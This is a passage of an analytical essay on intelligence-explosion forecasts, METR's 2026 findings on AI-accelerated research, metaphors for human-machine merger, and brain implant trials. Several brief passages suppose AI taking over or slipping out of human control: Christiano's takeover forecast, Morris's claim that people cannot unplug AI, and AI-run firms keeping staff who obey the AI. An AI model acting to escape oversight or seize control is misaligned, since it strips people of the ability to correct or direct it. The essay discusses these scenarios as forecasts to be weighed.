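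AI progress could also accelerate at only some tasks. Programs that find better algorithms might improve rapidly because computers can check the results, while progress in medicine or management continues at its old pace. AI would then speed up AI research without producing the economic explosion that Roodman's curve describes.

### Tasks that stay slow

The main objection to both loops is that the slowest essential step can hold back everything else. Suppose a research project has ten steps of equal length and AI makes nine of them instantaneous. The project gets a one-time tenfold speedup, and any further gain has to come from the tenth step.

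The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this problem into a model of growth. As Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, AI that automates research can produce a singularity in the model, but if a few essential tasks can't be automated, growth can stay ordinary even when machines do nearly everything else. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar result for AI research. If AI workers become more numerous but can't learn the remaining tasks, human labor becomes the limit and growth slows.

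This makes the threshold harder to cross than the earlier equation suggests, because γ may fall back as the easy tasks run out. But the objection doesn't show that any particular task will resist automation. If AI takes over the slow tasks fast enough, new bottlenecks can keep appearing without stopping the acceleration.

Experiments are the most plausible bottleneck in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and nearly all the rest for experiments. A million AI systems doing research could propose ideas far faster than the available chips could test them.

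Economists don't know how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that they largely could in a first model, which would allow a software loop to run freely. When the model accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI, they found almost no substitution, so progress would depend on how fast companies could build and power more computers. The choice between these models may matter more for the date of the singularity than anything in the historical record.

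The wider economy has physical limits too. Growth of 30 percent a year multiplies output almost fourteenfold in a decade. Unless the economy used energy far more efficiently, it would need a similar increase in energy supply. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that limits on land, energy and equipment could prevent explosive growth. They think governments could also restrict AI, though probably only with lasting worldwide cooperation. They complain that critics rarely calculate how much growth these limits would allow. That complaint is reasonable, but even a temporary limit could make a forecast wrong. For example, a ten-year wait for power stations would be enough to delay a singularity forecast for 2047 until 2057.

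Technology could advance a great deal without truly hyperbolic growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supposes that the effective number of researchers grows fivefold every year for a decade after AI matches the human research effort, while ideas get harder to find at about the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated. Under these assumptions, technology improves about fiftyfold, which would take more than 300 years at the usual pace. The calculation leaves out delays from slow experiments, so it is better evidence about the power of extra researchers than about what a real decade would bring.

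The economist William Nordhaus asked whether economic statistics already showed signs of an approaching singularity. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), he found that, on the trends he examined, economic growth would take 100 years or more to reach 20 percent a year.

Nordhaus's tests are useful because they look for changes that should appear across the economy and don't rely on the assumption that faster computers must produce faster growth. Like other extrapolations, though, they can't detect a feedback loop that has only just begun inside a few companies, because it doesn't yet show up in economic totals. Morris's Eastern scores up to 1900 similarly gave no sign of the growth that followed.

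### What the figures for 2026 can show

The most direct evidence about the loop comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

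Since October 2025, benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The estimate also falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. The philosopher Toby Ord gets the same figure in another way, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains. One of the models, Claude Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a single jump in ability. If that happened here, the underlying trend is less steep. The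 AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on the removed evidence rather than the scores.

Faster progress alone doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. A self-sustaining loop must speed up even when companies add no more people or chips, but companies are adding both. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Some of the recent acceleration may therefore come from a change in how companies use their computers, which they can't repeat indefinitely.

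Reports from Anthropic's staff suggest that bottlenecks already matter. Those who used its most capable internal model said that AI made them about twelve times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they are right, and the pace of progress has only doubled, much of the research process hasn't sped up as much. For example, making 55 percent of the work twelve times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged would double the overall speed. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, so the gap may partly reflect exaggeration. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this.

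80,000 Hours describes what continued acceleration might look like. Anthropic made two years of progress in the latest year, and it might make the next two years' worth in six months, the next in three months and the next in six weeks. These periods shrink like the doubling times of a hyperbola and would add up to a blow-up around October 2027. But METR has observed only the first reduction, from two years to one, which isn't enough to distinguish a hyperbola from a one-off increase in speed.

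METR's time horizons measure AI ability rather than the speed of research. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that horizons on its mainly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, notes an earlier estimate of seven months but puts growth at about tenfold a year, which is also a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but the November figure shows none so far.

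Horizons are growing faster than they did a few years ago, but the doubling time seems to have held fairly steady during 2026. A steady doubling time means exponential growth, so any date depends on the threshold chosen. The best public models had a horizon of about 27 hours in November 2026. If the trend continued, they would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of human work, in the autumn of 2028.

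Success on these tasks may not carry over to less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. This matters for the loop because choosing which experiments to run is a central part of research, and a computer can't easily grade the choice.

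Results from inside OpenAI also suggest that benchmarks exaggerate practical ability. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That implies a horizon of only a few hours on the company's own work. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for some kinds of programming. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between such results and the forecasts is growing. Still, doubling the success rate in seven months could strengthen the loop even if people remain essential.

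The economy as a whole shows much less. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, by the government's revised estimate. Axios reported that investment in AI facilities and consumer spending both helped. Companies are putting money into the loop, but building a data centre adds to output before anyone knows whether its AI will speed up research. One strong quarter in one country is also weak evidence of a long-term trend.

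Output per hour is a better measure of whether AI makes the economy more productive. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, it rose by 2.1 percent over the year, which is faster than the 1.4 percent average from 2005 to 2025 but no faster than in the decades before. Such modest growth shows that a loop inside AI research hasn't yet reached ordinary production. It doesn't rule out the loop itself, because companies may need years to reorganize around AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years.

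The financial side of the loop is growing much faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. These companies can spend the money on more chips, which is the step from money to researchers that Alexander describes.

Yet the rising rate doesn't require hyperbolic growth at any company. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company has $90 million in revenue that triples every year, and another has $10 million that grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The combined rate keeps rising toward tenfold a year but can never exceed it.

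### Do the newest forecasts support the old dates?

After METR's report on Anthropic, several forecasters moved their predictions earlier. The AI Futures Project, which models the arrival of advanced AI, now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Its member Eli Lifland had previously expected one around 2030. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who collects these forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

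These forecasts are close to von Foerster's 2026, Korotayev's 2027 and 2029, and Kurzweil's 2029. Of the three, only Kurzweil was forecasting AI. The match with von Foerster is almost certainly a coincidence, because his curve describes population and contains no information about when computers would learn to do research.

The shifting forecasts are another reason for doubt. Lifland moved his date by about three years in response to new evidence about AI, while the record of the past 12,000 years stayed the same. If AI progress slowed and he pushed his date back to 2035, it would move closer to Roodman's 2047 and further from Korotayev's 2029. Long-range forecasters have produced so many dates that one will usually be near whatever AI researchers currently expect.

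The two groups of forecasters also overlap. Christiano supplied the main idea of Alexander's essay, defended continuous acceleration against Garfinkel, and now makes one of the most dramatic predictions from AI trends. Davidson and Roodman use related models of growth. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people with different starting assumptions, though this doesn't make any of them wrong.

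A looser connection may be real, because AI needed advanced computers, large amounts of money and many trained researchers, and the long growth of population and technology made all of these possible. On that view, it isn't surprising that AI arrived in a century when population, wealth and research were all far larger than ever before. This shared cause could explain an agreement to within a century or so, but not to within a few years, since a different chip design or a less successful way of training neural networks could easily have delayed AI by decades.

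Roodman's date of 2047 is easier to test than the earlier dates because his curve also requires world output to be growing by about 15 percent a year by 2035. If AI caused a sudden jump to that rate after decades of ordinary growth, the date might be roughly right, but the path would look more like one of Hanson's new growth modes than the smooth curve that produced the date.

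## Comparisons used to describe a merger of human and machine

We couldn't tell from faster economic growth what will happen to people. Some forecasters expect humans and machines to merge. Nobody has seen such a merger, so they describe it by comparing it to something in biology. The table lists what each part stands for in five of these comparisons.

| Comparison | People | Machines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
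| Fig tree and wasp | One partner | The other partner | Two species that depend on each other |
| New layer of the brain | The existing brain | The new layer | The same person with a larger mind |
| Cells in a body | Cells | Not specified | One larger being |
| Nerve cells in a brain | Nerve cells | Nerve cells and the links between them | One planetary mind |
| Bacteria inside a larger cell | Either partner | The other partner | A new kind of organism |

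### The fig tree and the wasp

The psychologist Licklider (1960) began *Man-Computer Symbiosis* with a fig tree that only one species of insect can pollinate. The insect's larvae live and feed inside the fig, so neither species can do without the other. Licklider hoped that human brains and computers would soon work together as closely.

He had a practical reason. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours and found that he used about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments to the same measure, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. A computer could search, calculate and plot, while people chose the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results.

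Licklider contrasted this partnership with two other arrangements. With a tool that only extends the arm or the eye, a person stays in charge of everything. In a nearly automatic system, people do only the jobs that engineers failed to automate, "more to help than to be helped". In a symbiosis, the person and the computer both contribute to decisions, though Licklider expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". A computer in 1960 was much faster than a person and too expensive to sit idle between one user's requests, so he wanted many users to share it.

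Figs and their wasps depend on each other completely, but they haven't merged in tens of millions of years. Each species still has its own offspring. Licklider didn't expect the partnership between humans and machines to last nearly as long, because he thought machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking.

### Kurzweil's extra layer

Kurzweil compares the link between brain and cloud that he expects in the 2030s to an earlier enlargement of the neocortex. Our ancestors' brains grew greatly over the past two million years, and he credits the extra neocortex with making language, art and science possible. If he is right, another layer might bring abilities we can't picture.

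In this comparison, each person stays the same person and gains a bigger mind, rather than joining a larger being. Kurzweil writes in *Reinventing humanity* that we will combine computer power with "the knowledge, skills, and personality quirks that make us human".

It is less clear that the human part would stay in control. COSM's *Tech pioneer Ray Kurzweil* quotes Kurzweil as expecting the non-biological part of our thinking to be "much better" than the biological part ten years after the link. The same article describes people becoming "apps of our smart computers".

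The history of the brain gives Kurzweil some support. The neocortex is about four times as large as the rest of the human brain, yet much older parts still produce hunger and fear, and much of what the neocortex does is satisfy them. A cloud layer might serve its owner in the same way. But Kurzweil expects minds to expand millions of times by 2045, and nothing in the brain's history shows that a part that small could keep directing the whole.

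Ownership is another difference. The neocortex develops inside one animal from that animal's genes and dies with it, whereas a cloud layer would run on a company's computers, and the company could alter it, use parts of it for other customers or switch it off.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, suspects that pride explains some of the appeal of merging with AI. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, he suggests that people used to being the cleverest in the room may hope a merger will let them keep that position. He thinks a more radical plan, to scan a brain and run it on a computer, will be unrealistic for a long time.

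### Cells in a body

Morris used a more drastic comparison for the singularity that Kurzweil expects in 2045. He wrote that we would evolve into a merged being as far ahead of *Homo sapiens* as a human is of their own cells. This being would have "a single global consciousness". Patheos' *We’ll be a cell of a greater organism* reproduces the passage from a book review.

A person would then be part of something else. A skin cell can't know that it belongs to someone who is reading a book, and if the comparison holds, people would understand as little of what the merged being was doing and wouldn't control it. The blogger at Patheos objects that the idea makes "a great worldview for totalitarianism". That is a fair warning about using bodies as a model for society, because a body routinely sacrifices its cells. In a human embryo, for example, the cells between the fingers die so that the fingers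 can separate.

The cells of a body all descend from one fertilized egg and stay together after it divides, so strictly speaking they don't merge. They also carry almost the same genes, so a skin cell that leaves no descendants of its own still helps pass on its genes through the body's eggs or sperm. This is why cells can give up independent reproduction. People don't share their genes to nearly that extent, and computers have no genes.

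The comparison also can't show how large the change would be. Morris told Stanford News that the next 100 years might produce enhanced "post-humans" as far removed from us as we are from Neanderthals. That change would be enormous, but much smaller than the step from a cell to a body.

### A planetary brain

The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who died in 1955, believed that human thought was forming a new layer around the Earth. He called this layer the noosphere and expected minds to draw together until they reached a final unity, the Omega Point. Later writers gave the idea a technical form called the global brain. They compare people and their computers to nerve cells, and the internet to the fibres that connect them. Intelligence would belong to the whole network, with no central part in control.

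Teilhard thought that people would become more fully themselves by uniting, which is the opposite of what happens to a cell in a body. The comparison to a global brain is less clear about whether people would remain individuals, because nerve cells stay separate but have no plans of their own.

The comparison between people connected by the internet and a planetary brain fails in two ways. People use the internet to compete and quarrel as well as to cooperate, so connecting more of them doesn't give them a common purpose. And brains evolved because animals with better brains left more offspring. The Earth has no offspring and no rivals, so natural selection can't improve a planetary brain.

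Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, compare the future to a city rather than a single mind. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain didn't understand what the accounts did for the whole economy, but the system worked. Evans et al. expect people to join and leave teams with AI many times a day. One person might direct many AI agents in the morning and share a single AI with many other people in the afternoon.

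Part of their evidence is the finding that two models that reason step by step, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce something like a debate among several points of view, and that this debate accounts for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. This is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but weaker evidence that a merger of human and machine would resemble a city rather than a planetary mind. All the voices belong to one model, and a planetary mind could contain disagreement too.

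The point about changing teams is more persuasive. Cells can't leave one body and join another, but people move between groups, and most now use AI in this loose way. Comparing the merger to a city also makes the question of control more familiar. Evans and colleagues want institutions in which AI systems and people check one another, such as a labour department's AI that examines a company's hiring program for bias.

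### Bacteria that became part of a cell

The complex cells of animals, plants and fungi began roughly two billion years ago, when a bacterium came to live inside another kind of microbe, an archaeon. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. They have lost most of their genes and can't live on their own.

In 2025 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg used this history to ask whether humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual, a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole. In their scenario, people could become parts of an entity that AI coordinates, according to Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). AI would resemble a cell's nucleus, which holds most of the genes and regulates the rest of the cell. People would provide bodies, energy and children.

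Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, suggests that humans may not end up in charge of a partnership they begin with AI. They could become like mitochondria, with "an essential but subordinate role", even though they created AI.

Agüera y Arcas uses the same comparison more hopefully. He describes the Industrial Revolution as a symbiosis between people and heat engines, which released energy much as mitochondria did, and he sees AI as another such partnership. A summary of his talk, Long Now Foundation's *What is Intelligence?* (2025), describes human thinking as taking on a new role, as the ancient microbes did.

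Agüera y Arcas also thinks it rarely makes sense to ask which partner dominates. Farmers seem to control wheat, but growing it also tied them to their fields. He cites the anthropologist James C. Scott, who argued that farming damaged people's health and freedom for thousands of years. Agüera y Arcas admits that AI is a special case, because a program that has learned human behaviour can imitate jealous and controlling people. His farming example isn't very reassuring either, because if Scott is right, a partnership can succeed in evolutionary terms, with ever more people and wheat, while most of the people in it are worse off.

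Rainey and Hochberg recognize a flaw in the comparison with mitochondria. The two microbes had lived and reproduced separately before they joined, whereas people made AI. Rainey looked for cases in which a living thing produced its own future partner. His clearest example of a new lineage is cancer in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, where cancer cells have escaped from the animal in which they arose and now spread from one animal to another. These cells evolve separately from their hosts and harm them. Rainey adds that such a lineage could in principle become a useful part of its host's life cycle, and that something similar has happened in experiments with microbes.

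### The conditions for a transition

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out a general theory of such events in 1995. In a major evolutionary transition, units that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Their eight examples include genes joining to form chromosomes, the origin of complex cells, the origin of animals and plants from single cells, and colonies in which most members never breed. The parts also divide the work, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear. A successful transition must also control conflict, because a part that multiplies at the expense of the others can destroy the whole, as cancer does.

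Their last example, human society with language, fits the definition badly, since people still have their own children. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, therefore distinguishes changes in how information is stored from changes that also create a new individual. Much of the disagreement about AI depends on this distinction. Agüera y Arcas counts AI as a major transition because it joins people and machines in more powerful partnerships, but humans and AI have not yet met Rainey's stricter standard of forming a new individual.

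Shared reproduction is the condition that humans and AI are furthest from meeting. People have children and companies build new models independently of each other. Rainey proposes that a government could connect the two by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Children would then inherit a particular combination of human and AI. These combinations would differ, and those that left more children would become more common. This would not require changing human genes. Parents already do a little of it when they hand down phones, apps and subscriptions.

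Rainey supports the idea with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. His colleagues put equal mixtures of the two into 60 small wells. Every two days they discarded half the wells and used two samples from each of the others to start 60 new ones. When they chose the surviving wells at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every well after 35 rounds. The mixtures lasted when they instead kept the wells whose colour was closest to yellow, which meant an even mixture of red and green.

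An outside rule can therefore hold two competing partners together. But the researchers had to keep enforcing the rule, and they didn't show that either strain had come to need the other. Rainey expects longer selection to make the strains depend on each other, and the rule would then be unnecessary. Mathematical models support this prediction, but only for simple communities of cells.

One objection is that people have handed down hammers for thousands of years without merging with them. Rainey replies that AI, unlike a hammer, can learn from its user and respond immediately, so humans and AI could adapt to each other much faster.

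The division of labour is much further along. Agüera y Arcas contrasts city dwellers with the Pirahã of the Amazon, who can enter the jungle with no tools and come out three days later with baskets of food. He also imagines a nuclear explosion high above the United States that destroys most electronics. In 1924, when only half of American households had electricity, such an explosion would not have been a catastrophe. Today it could cause mass death by cutting off supplies of water and food and stopping transport. The example shows how much people depend on machines, though mostly on ordinary electronics rather than AI. AI depends even more on people, who build its chips and power stations.

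That mutual dependence may not last. A cell keeps its mitochondria because it needs the energy they supply. If machines could do every job, as in the models of explosive growth, people would have no work to contribute and the division of labour would disappear.

Humans and AI also lack the kind of inheritance that limits conflict between a cell and its mitochondria. A mitochondrion can reach the next generation only if its host reproduces, so seriously harming the host doesn't help it spread. In most animals, mitochondria come from the mother alone, which keeps two sets from competing in the same cell. Rainey suggests children might likewise do best with AI from only one parent.

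Present AI models spread differently. One model serves millions of unrelated people, and an update can reach all of them at once. Its success depends on sales rather than on how many children its users have, so it could spread widely even if it harmed those users. In this respect it is more like a virus than a mitochondrion. Rainey's scheme would remove some of this conflict between the AI's spread and its users' interests, but it would create a new danger because a government or religious group could alter the AI that parents pass on.

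His 2026 article describes a route through business that wouldn't depend on human families. If a company's AI contained its routines, training methods and rules for making decisions, the owners could copy the AI to start another company that closely resembled the first. Companies would then have something like offspring, and competition would favour those that copied themselves most reliably. Each company would combine people and AI, but the people would be replaceable, and the company would hire and keep those who followed the AI's instructions.

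### Doubts about the larger being

Rainey doesn't think that human groups will become like beehives, because their members are too different genetically and would each have strong reasons to put their own children first. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a collection that includes Rainey's 2023 article, points out that it is hard to judge whether any description of a higher-level organism is right if that organism doesn't exist yet or is only starting to appear.

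Researchers disagree about whether humans have already gone through such a transition. Two contributors to the collection argue that culturally distinct groups of people became something like organisms more than 500,000 years ago, and possibly two million years ago. Another thinks whole societies are slowly turning into crude organisms.

Open Forum's *Is AI intelligent?* links Agüera y Arcas's work to a larger dispute between Lynn Margulis, who stressed that new forms of life arise when organisms combine, and Richard Dawkins, who stressed natural selection through competition. The review suggests that natural selection may lose its central place if Agüera y Arcas is right. This exaggerates the conflict. Even when two organisms join to create something new, selection still determines whether the combination survives, which is why Rainey pays so much attention to inheritance.

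Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what else a human–AI combination would need before it had a mind of its own. An evolutionary merger and a merger of minds could each happen without the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. An oak tree is a single individual in evolution but has no mind, so the transition that Rainey describes could happen without producing any shared consciousness. A person with Kurzweil's extra layer would have a merged mind, but no evolutionary transition would have taken place if that person's children were born with ordinary brains and had to buy their own connection.

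### Can a comparison supply a date?

None of the dates given with these comparisons came from biology. Kurzweil calculated 2045 from the price of computing, and Morris borrowed the date from him. Licklider relied on a study group for the US Air Force, which estimated that machines wouldn't do much militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop the human-machine partnership he proposed and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Teilhard expected the union of minds to accelerate, but he thought it still had a very long time ahead of it.

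The biological record gives no schedule either. Life had existed for about two billion years before complex cells appeared, and as far as biologists know, the partnership that produced them succeeded only once. Multicellular life, by contrast, evolved independently many times.

Agüera y Arcas argues that major transitions are coming faster, and that this isn't just because we know less about the distant past. In his view, each transition produces better learners, which reach the next one sooner. The mechanism is plausible, but he doesn't measure the rate. He also adds farming, cities, industry and AI to Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list, all from the past 12,000 years, which makes the recent part of the list much more crowded.

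This problem also affects the lists of turning points. In Antikythera's conversation *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas says that organisms combine all the time and that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry identified only "the really big ones". If the number of transitions depends on how closely an author looks, the gaps between them can't show when the next one is due.

Rainey calls a transition between humans and AI "imminently realizable" but gives no year. He means a society could introduce the necessary rules soon. Natural selection would still have to act over many human generations. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days, while 35 human generations would take roughly 900 to 1,050 years.

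Even a large reproductive advantage would spread slowly. If one combination of human and AI left 10 percent more children than all the others, it would take about 48 generations, or 1,200 to 1,450 years, to grow from 1 percent of the population to half, according to a new calculation. A transition of this kind could begin before 2045 but could not be close to complete by then.

Companies could copy themselves much faster, perhaps within months. The date would depend on when AI becomes able to run most of a business and whether owners and governments allow it to. According to the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, Rainey and Hochberg similarly expect the broader outcome to depend less on technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship between humans and AI.

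## Whether humans merge with machines or are replaced by them

Ian Morris ended his 2010 book expecting people and machines to merge. He thought that everyone in the richest regions might gain instant recall of all the world's information this century, with their brains "networked like—or into—a giant computer". By 2023, when Rob Wiblin read him the passage in an interview for 80,000 Hours, Morris doubted it. He still expected humanity to change beyond recognition, but he thought a machine intelligence might not want to share its existence with people, and he said its main goal would probably not be to make Ray Kurzweil live forever.

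This argument assumes that the machine has wishes of its own and that those wishes decide whether humans merge with it. But a company can sell brain implants without the software's consent. Morris replies that people already can't simply unplug AI and that their control over it will weaken. He may be right, but then his doubt about merging depends on a larger claim about whether humans or machines will be in charge.

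Wiblin thinks merged minds could become the main kind on Earth only if a worldwide effort suppressed minds that run entirely on machines. Machines don't age, people can copy them quickly, and they improve with every generation of chips, while the human brain has barely changed shape in 200,000 years. Wiblin therefore expects a mind tied to a brain to fall behind one that isn't, whatever goals the machines have.

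### Birds, horses and Neanderthals

Wiblin compared a merged mind to a flying machine made partly of birds, which nineteenth-century inventors might have expected to build. A bird adds nothing to an aircraft and would severely limit its design, so at best it could be a passenger. Morris agreed, adding that nobody could scale a sparrow up into a 747. He also pointed out that chess programs first beat people by searching through huge numbers of moves, which is not how people play.

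The comparison is a good argument against the idea that the most capable mind must contain a human brain. But it assumes that a brain would contribute as little to thinking as a bird does to a jet, which is the point in dispute. It also overlooks that engineers design airliners around passengers, even though passengers contribute nothing to lift. If people keep control of AI, they may likewise insist that it carries them along. That would make them dependent on AI rather than merged with it, since a passenger isn't part of the aircraft.

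Morris took another comparison from a paper by his Stanford colleague Matt Lowenstein. People domesticated horses in Central Asia about 5,000 years ago and kept finding new uses for them, so the number of horses grew enormously. Despite this long partnership, their number fell by more than 90 percent after the internal combustion engine arrived and could do their work.

The comparison with horses is a fair warning to anyone who expects today's cooperation with AI to last. But horses owned nothing, and their owners decided how many to breed, while people own the machines and decide for themselves whether to have children. People could lose their jobs to AI and still keep both powers, so the comparison supports a forecast of a collapse in human numbers only if people have already lost control.

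Morris's most extreme comparison is with the Neanderthals. He thinks they probably couldn't conceive of the threat from *Homo sapiens*, let alone organize against it, and that people may understand machine intelligence just as poorly. But Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, and researchers still disagree about why Neanderthals died out, so superior intelligence may not have decided the outcome. The two groups also had children together, and most people outside Africa get around 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals, so the example includes a merger, though a very unequal one, as well as a replacement.

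Neanderthals and modern humans also lived off the same land and animals. Machines don't need food, so Morris sees energy as a more likely cause of conflict. But he suspects that a superintelligence could find new energy sources so large that human consumption would hardly matter to it.

### The case for merging

Kurzweil expects people to avoid this competition by making the machines part of themselves. If they connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s, further progress in AI will make them more capable instead of leaving them behind. But he expects AI to match people by 2029, before these connections exist, so for some years the most capable systems would have no human part.

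Wiblin's objection also becomes stronger as the machine part grows. Once it has thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, as Kurzweil predicts, it might work almost as well without its owner. The best reply is that people might choose to merge for their own benefit, even if a separate machine were cheaper and better. The date would then depend on what people want and what governments allow, which can't be predicted from a curve of computing prices.

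Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argues in *The Merge* (2017) that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so a merger is probably the best outcome for people. Without one, he expects humanity to serve as a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer) and then fade away.

Altman reports that most guesses in Silicon Valley fall between 2025 and 2075. This range combines guesses about when humans and machines will merge with guesses about a very different event, when AI or a genetically enhanced species will surpass humans.

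Altman's essay explains why a merger might be desirable but gives much less reason to think it will happen. In a reply, Hudson (2017) objected that Altman assumes the machines will want to bring us with them. A merger also isn't the only way to avoid conflict. Altman wants a single team whose members care about one another's welfare, and people form such teams without joining their brains.

Altman defines merging so broadly that his forecast could hardly turn out wrong. He suggests it could mean becoming close friends with a chatbot, and he believes it has already begun because phones and social media steer what people do. In a later essay, quoted by TechRadar, he writes that "the merge happens slowly". By May 2026 he was saying that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", as The Nation (2026) reports. OpenAI has also invested in physical merging. According to *The Merge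 is a Business Plan* (2026), the company led a January 2026 investment in Merge Labs, Altman's brain–computer interface company.

### What brain implants can do

Current trials of brain-computer interfaces are meant to help people with paralysis speak or use a computer. Electrodes record signals from the parts of the brain that control movement or speech, and software translates those signals into words or cursor movements.

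| System | People | Electrodes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate, implants from 2004 to 2019 | 14 | 96 per implant | Signals for up to 7.3 years |
| BrainGate speech implant | 1 | 256 | 56 words a minute; cursor at 2.9 bits a second |
| Neuralink | More than 30 | About 1,000 | Cursor at 8 to 10 bits a second for several people |
| Paradromics' Connexus | 1 | More than 400 | Conversation in real time |

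The best evidence of everyday use of a brain implant comes from a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, report that he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He communicated almost two million words and kept a full-time job. When he tried to say words shown on a screen, the software correctly identified more than 99 percent of them.

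Neuralink has the fastest cursor control, and its best users now do about as well as an able-bodied person using a mouse, who averages 8 to 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays* (2026), which relies on the company's own publications, several participants have reached that range and one has exceeded it. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) says that several have exceeded it.

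Connexus is a newer device made by Paradromics. The company reports that in September 2026 the device's first user, a woman in Michigan, answered open questions and spoke to her grandchildren by phone (Paradromics, 2026). Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes another system, tested on two people, that reached a typing speed of 22 words a minute.

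The implants can last for years, but their performance varies. In the BrainGate study of 14 people, only 36 percent of an implant's electrodes picked up individual neurons on average, though this share fell by just seven percentage points over the recording period. Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026) also cites an earlier safety report on 14 participants, which counted 68 device-related problems, mostly skin irritation, and six serious events linked to the device or the surgery. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds the safety evidence too fragmented to call any type of implant generally safe.

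Surgeons can implant Synchron's Stentrode, a mesh of electrodes, through a vein in the neck without opening the skull. This route makes it the closest existing device to the blood-cell-sized machines that Kurzweil described in 2013. Ten people used the first version to send messages, shop and bank online. In November 2026 the company stopped recruiting for trials of the second version because of a faulty connecting cable, according to the Russian technology site iXBT.

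One recent demonstration looks more like a merger. In October 2026, a Neuralink participant who can't speak used his implant to give instructions to Grok, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) adds that this was a prototype tested with one person and that the company has published no figures for its speed or accuracy. This is a remarkable gain for him, but Grok still runs outside his head and receives his command much as it would if he had dictated it to a phone.

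### Ten bits a second

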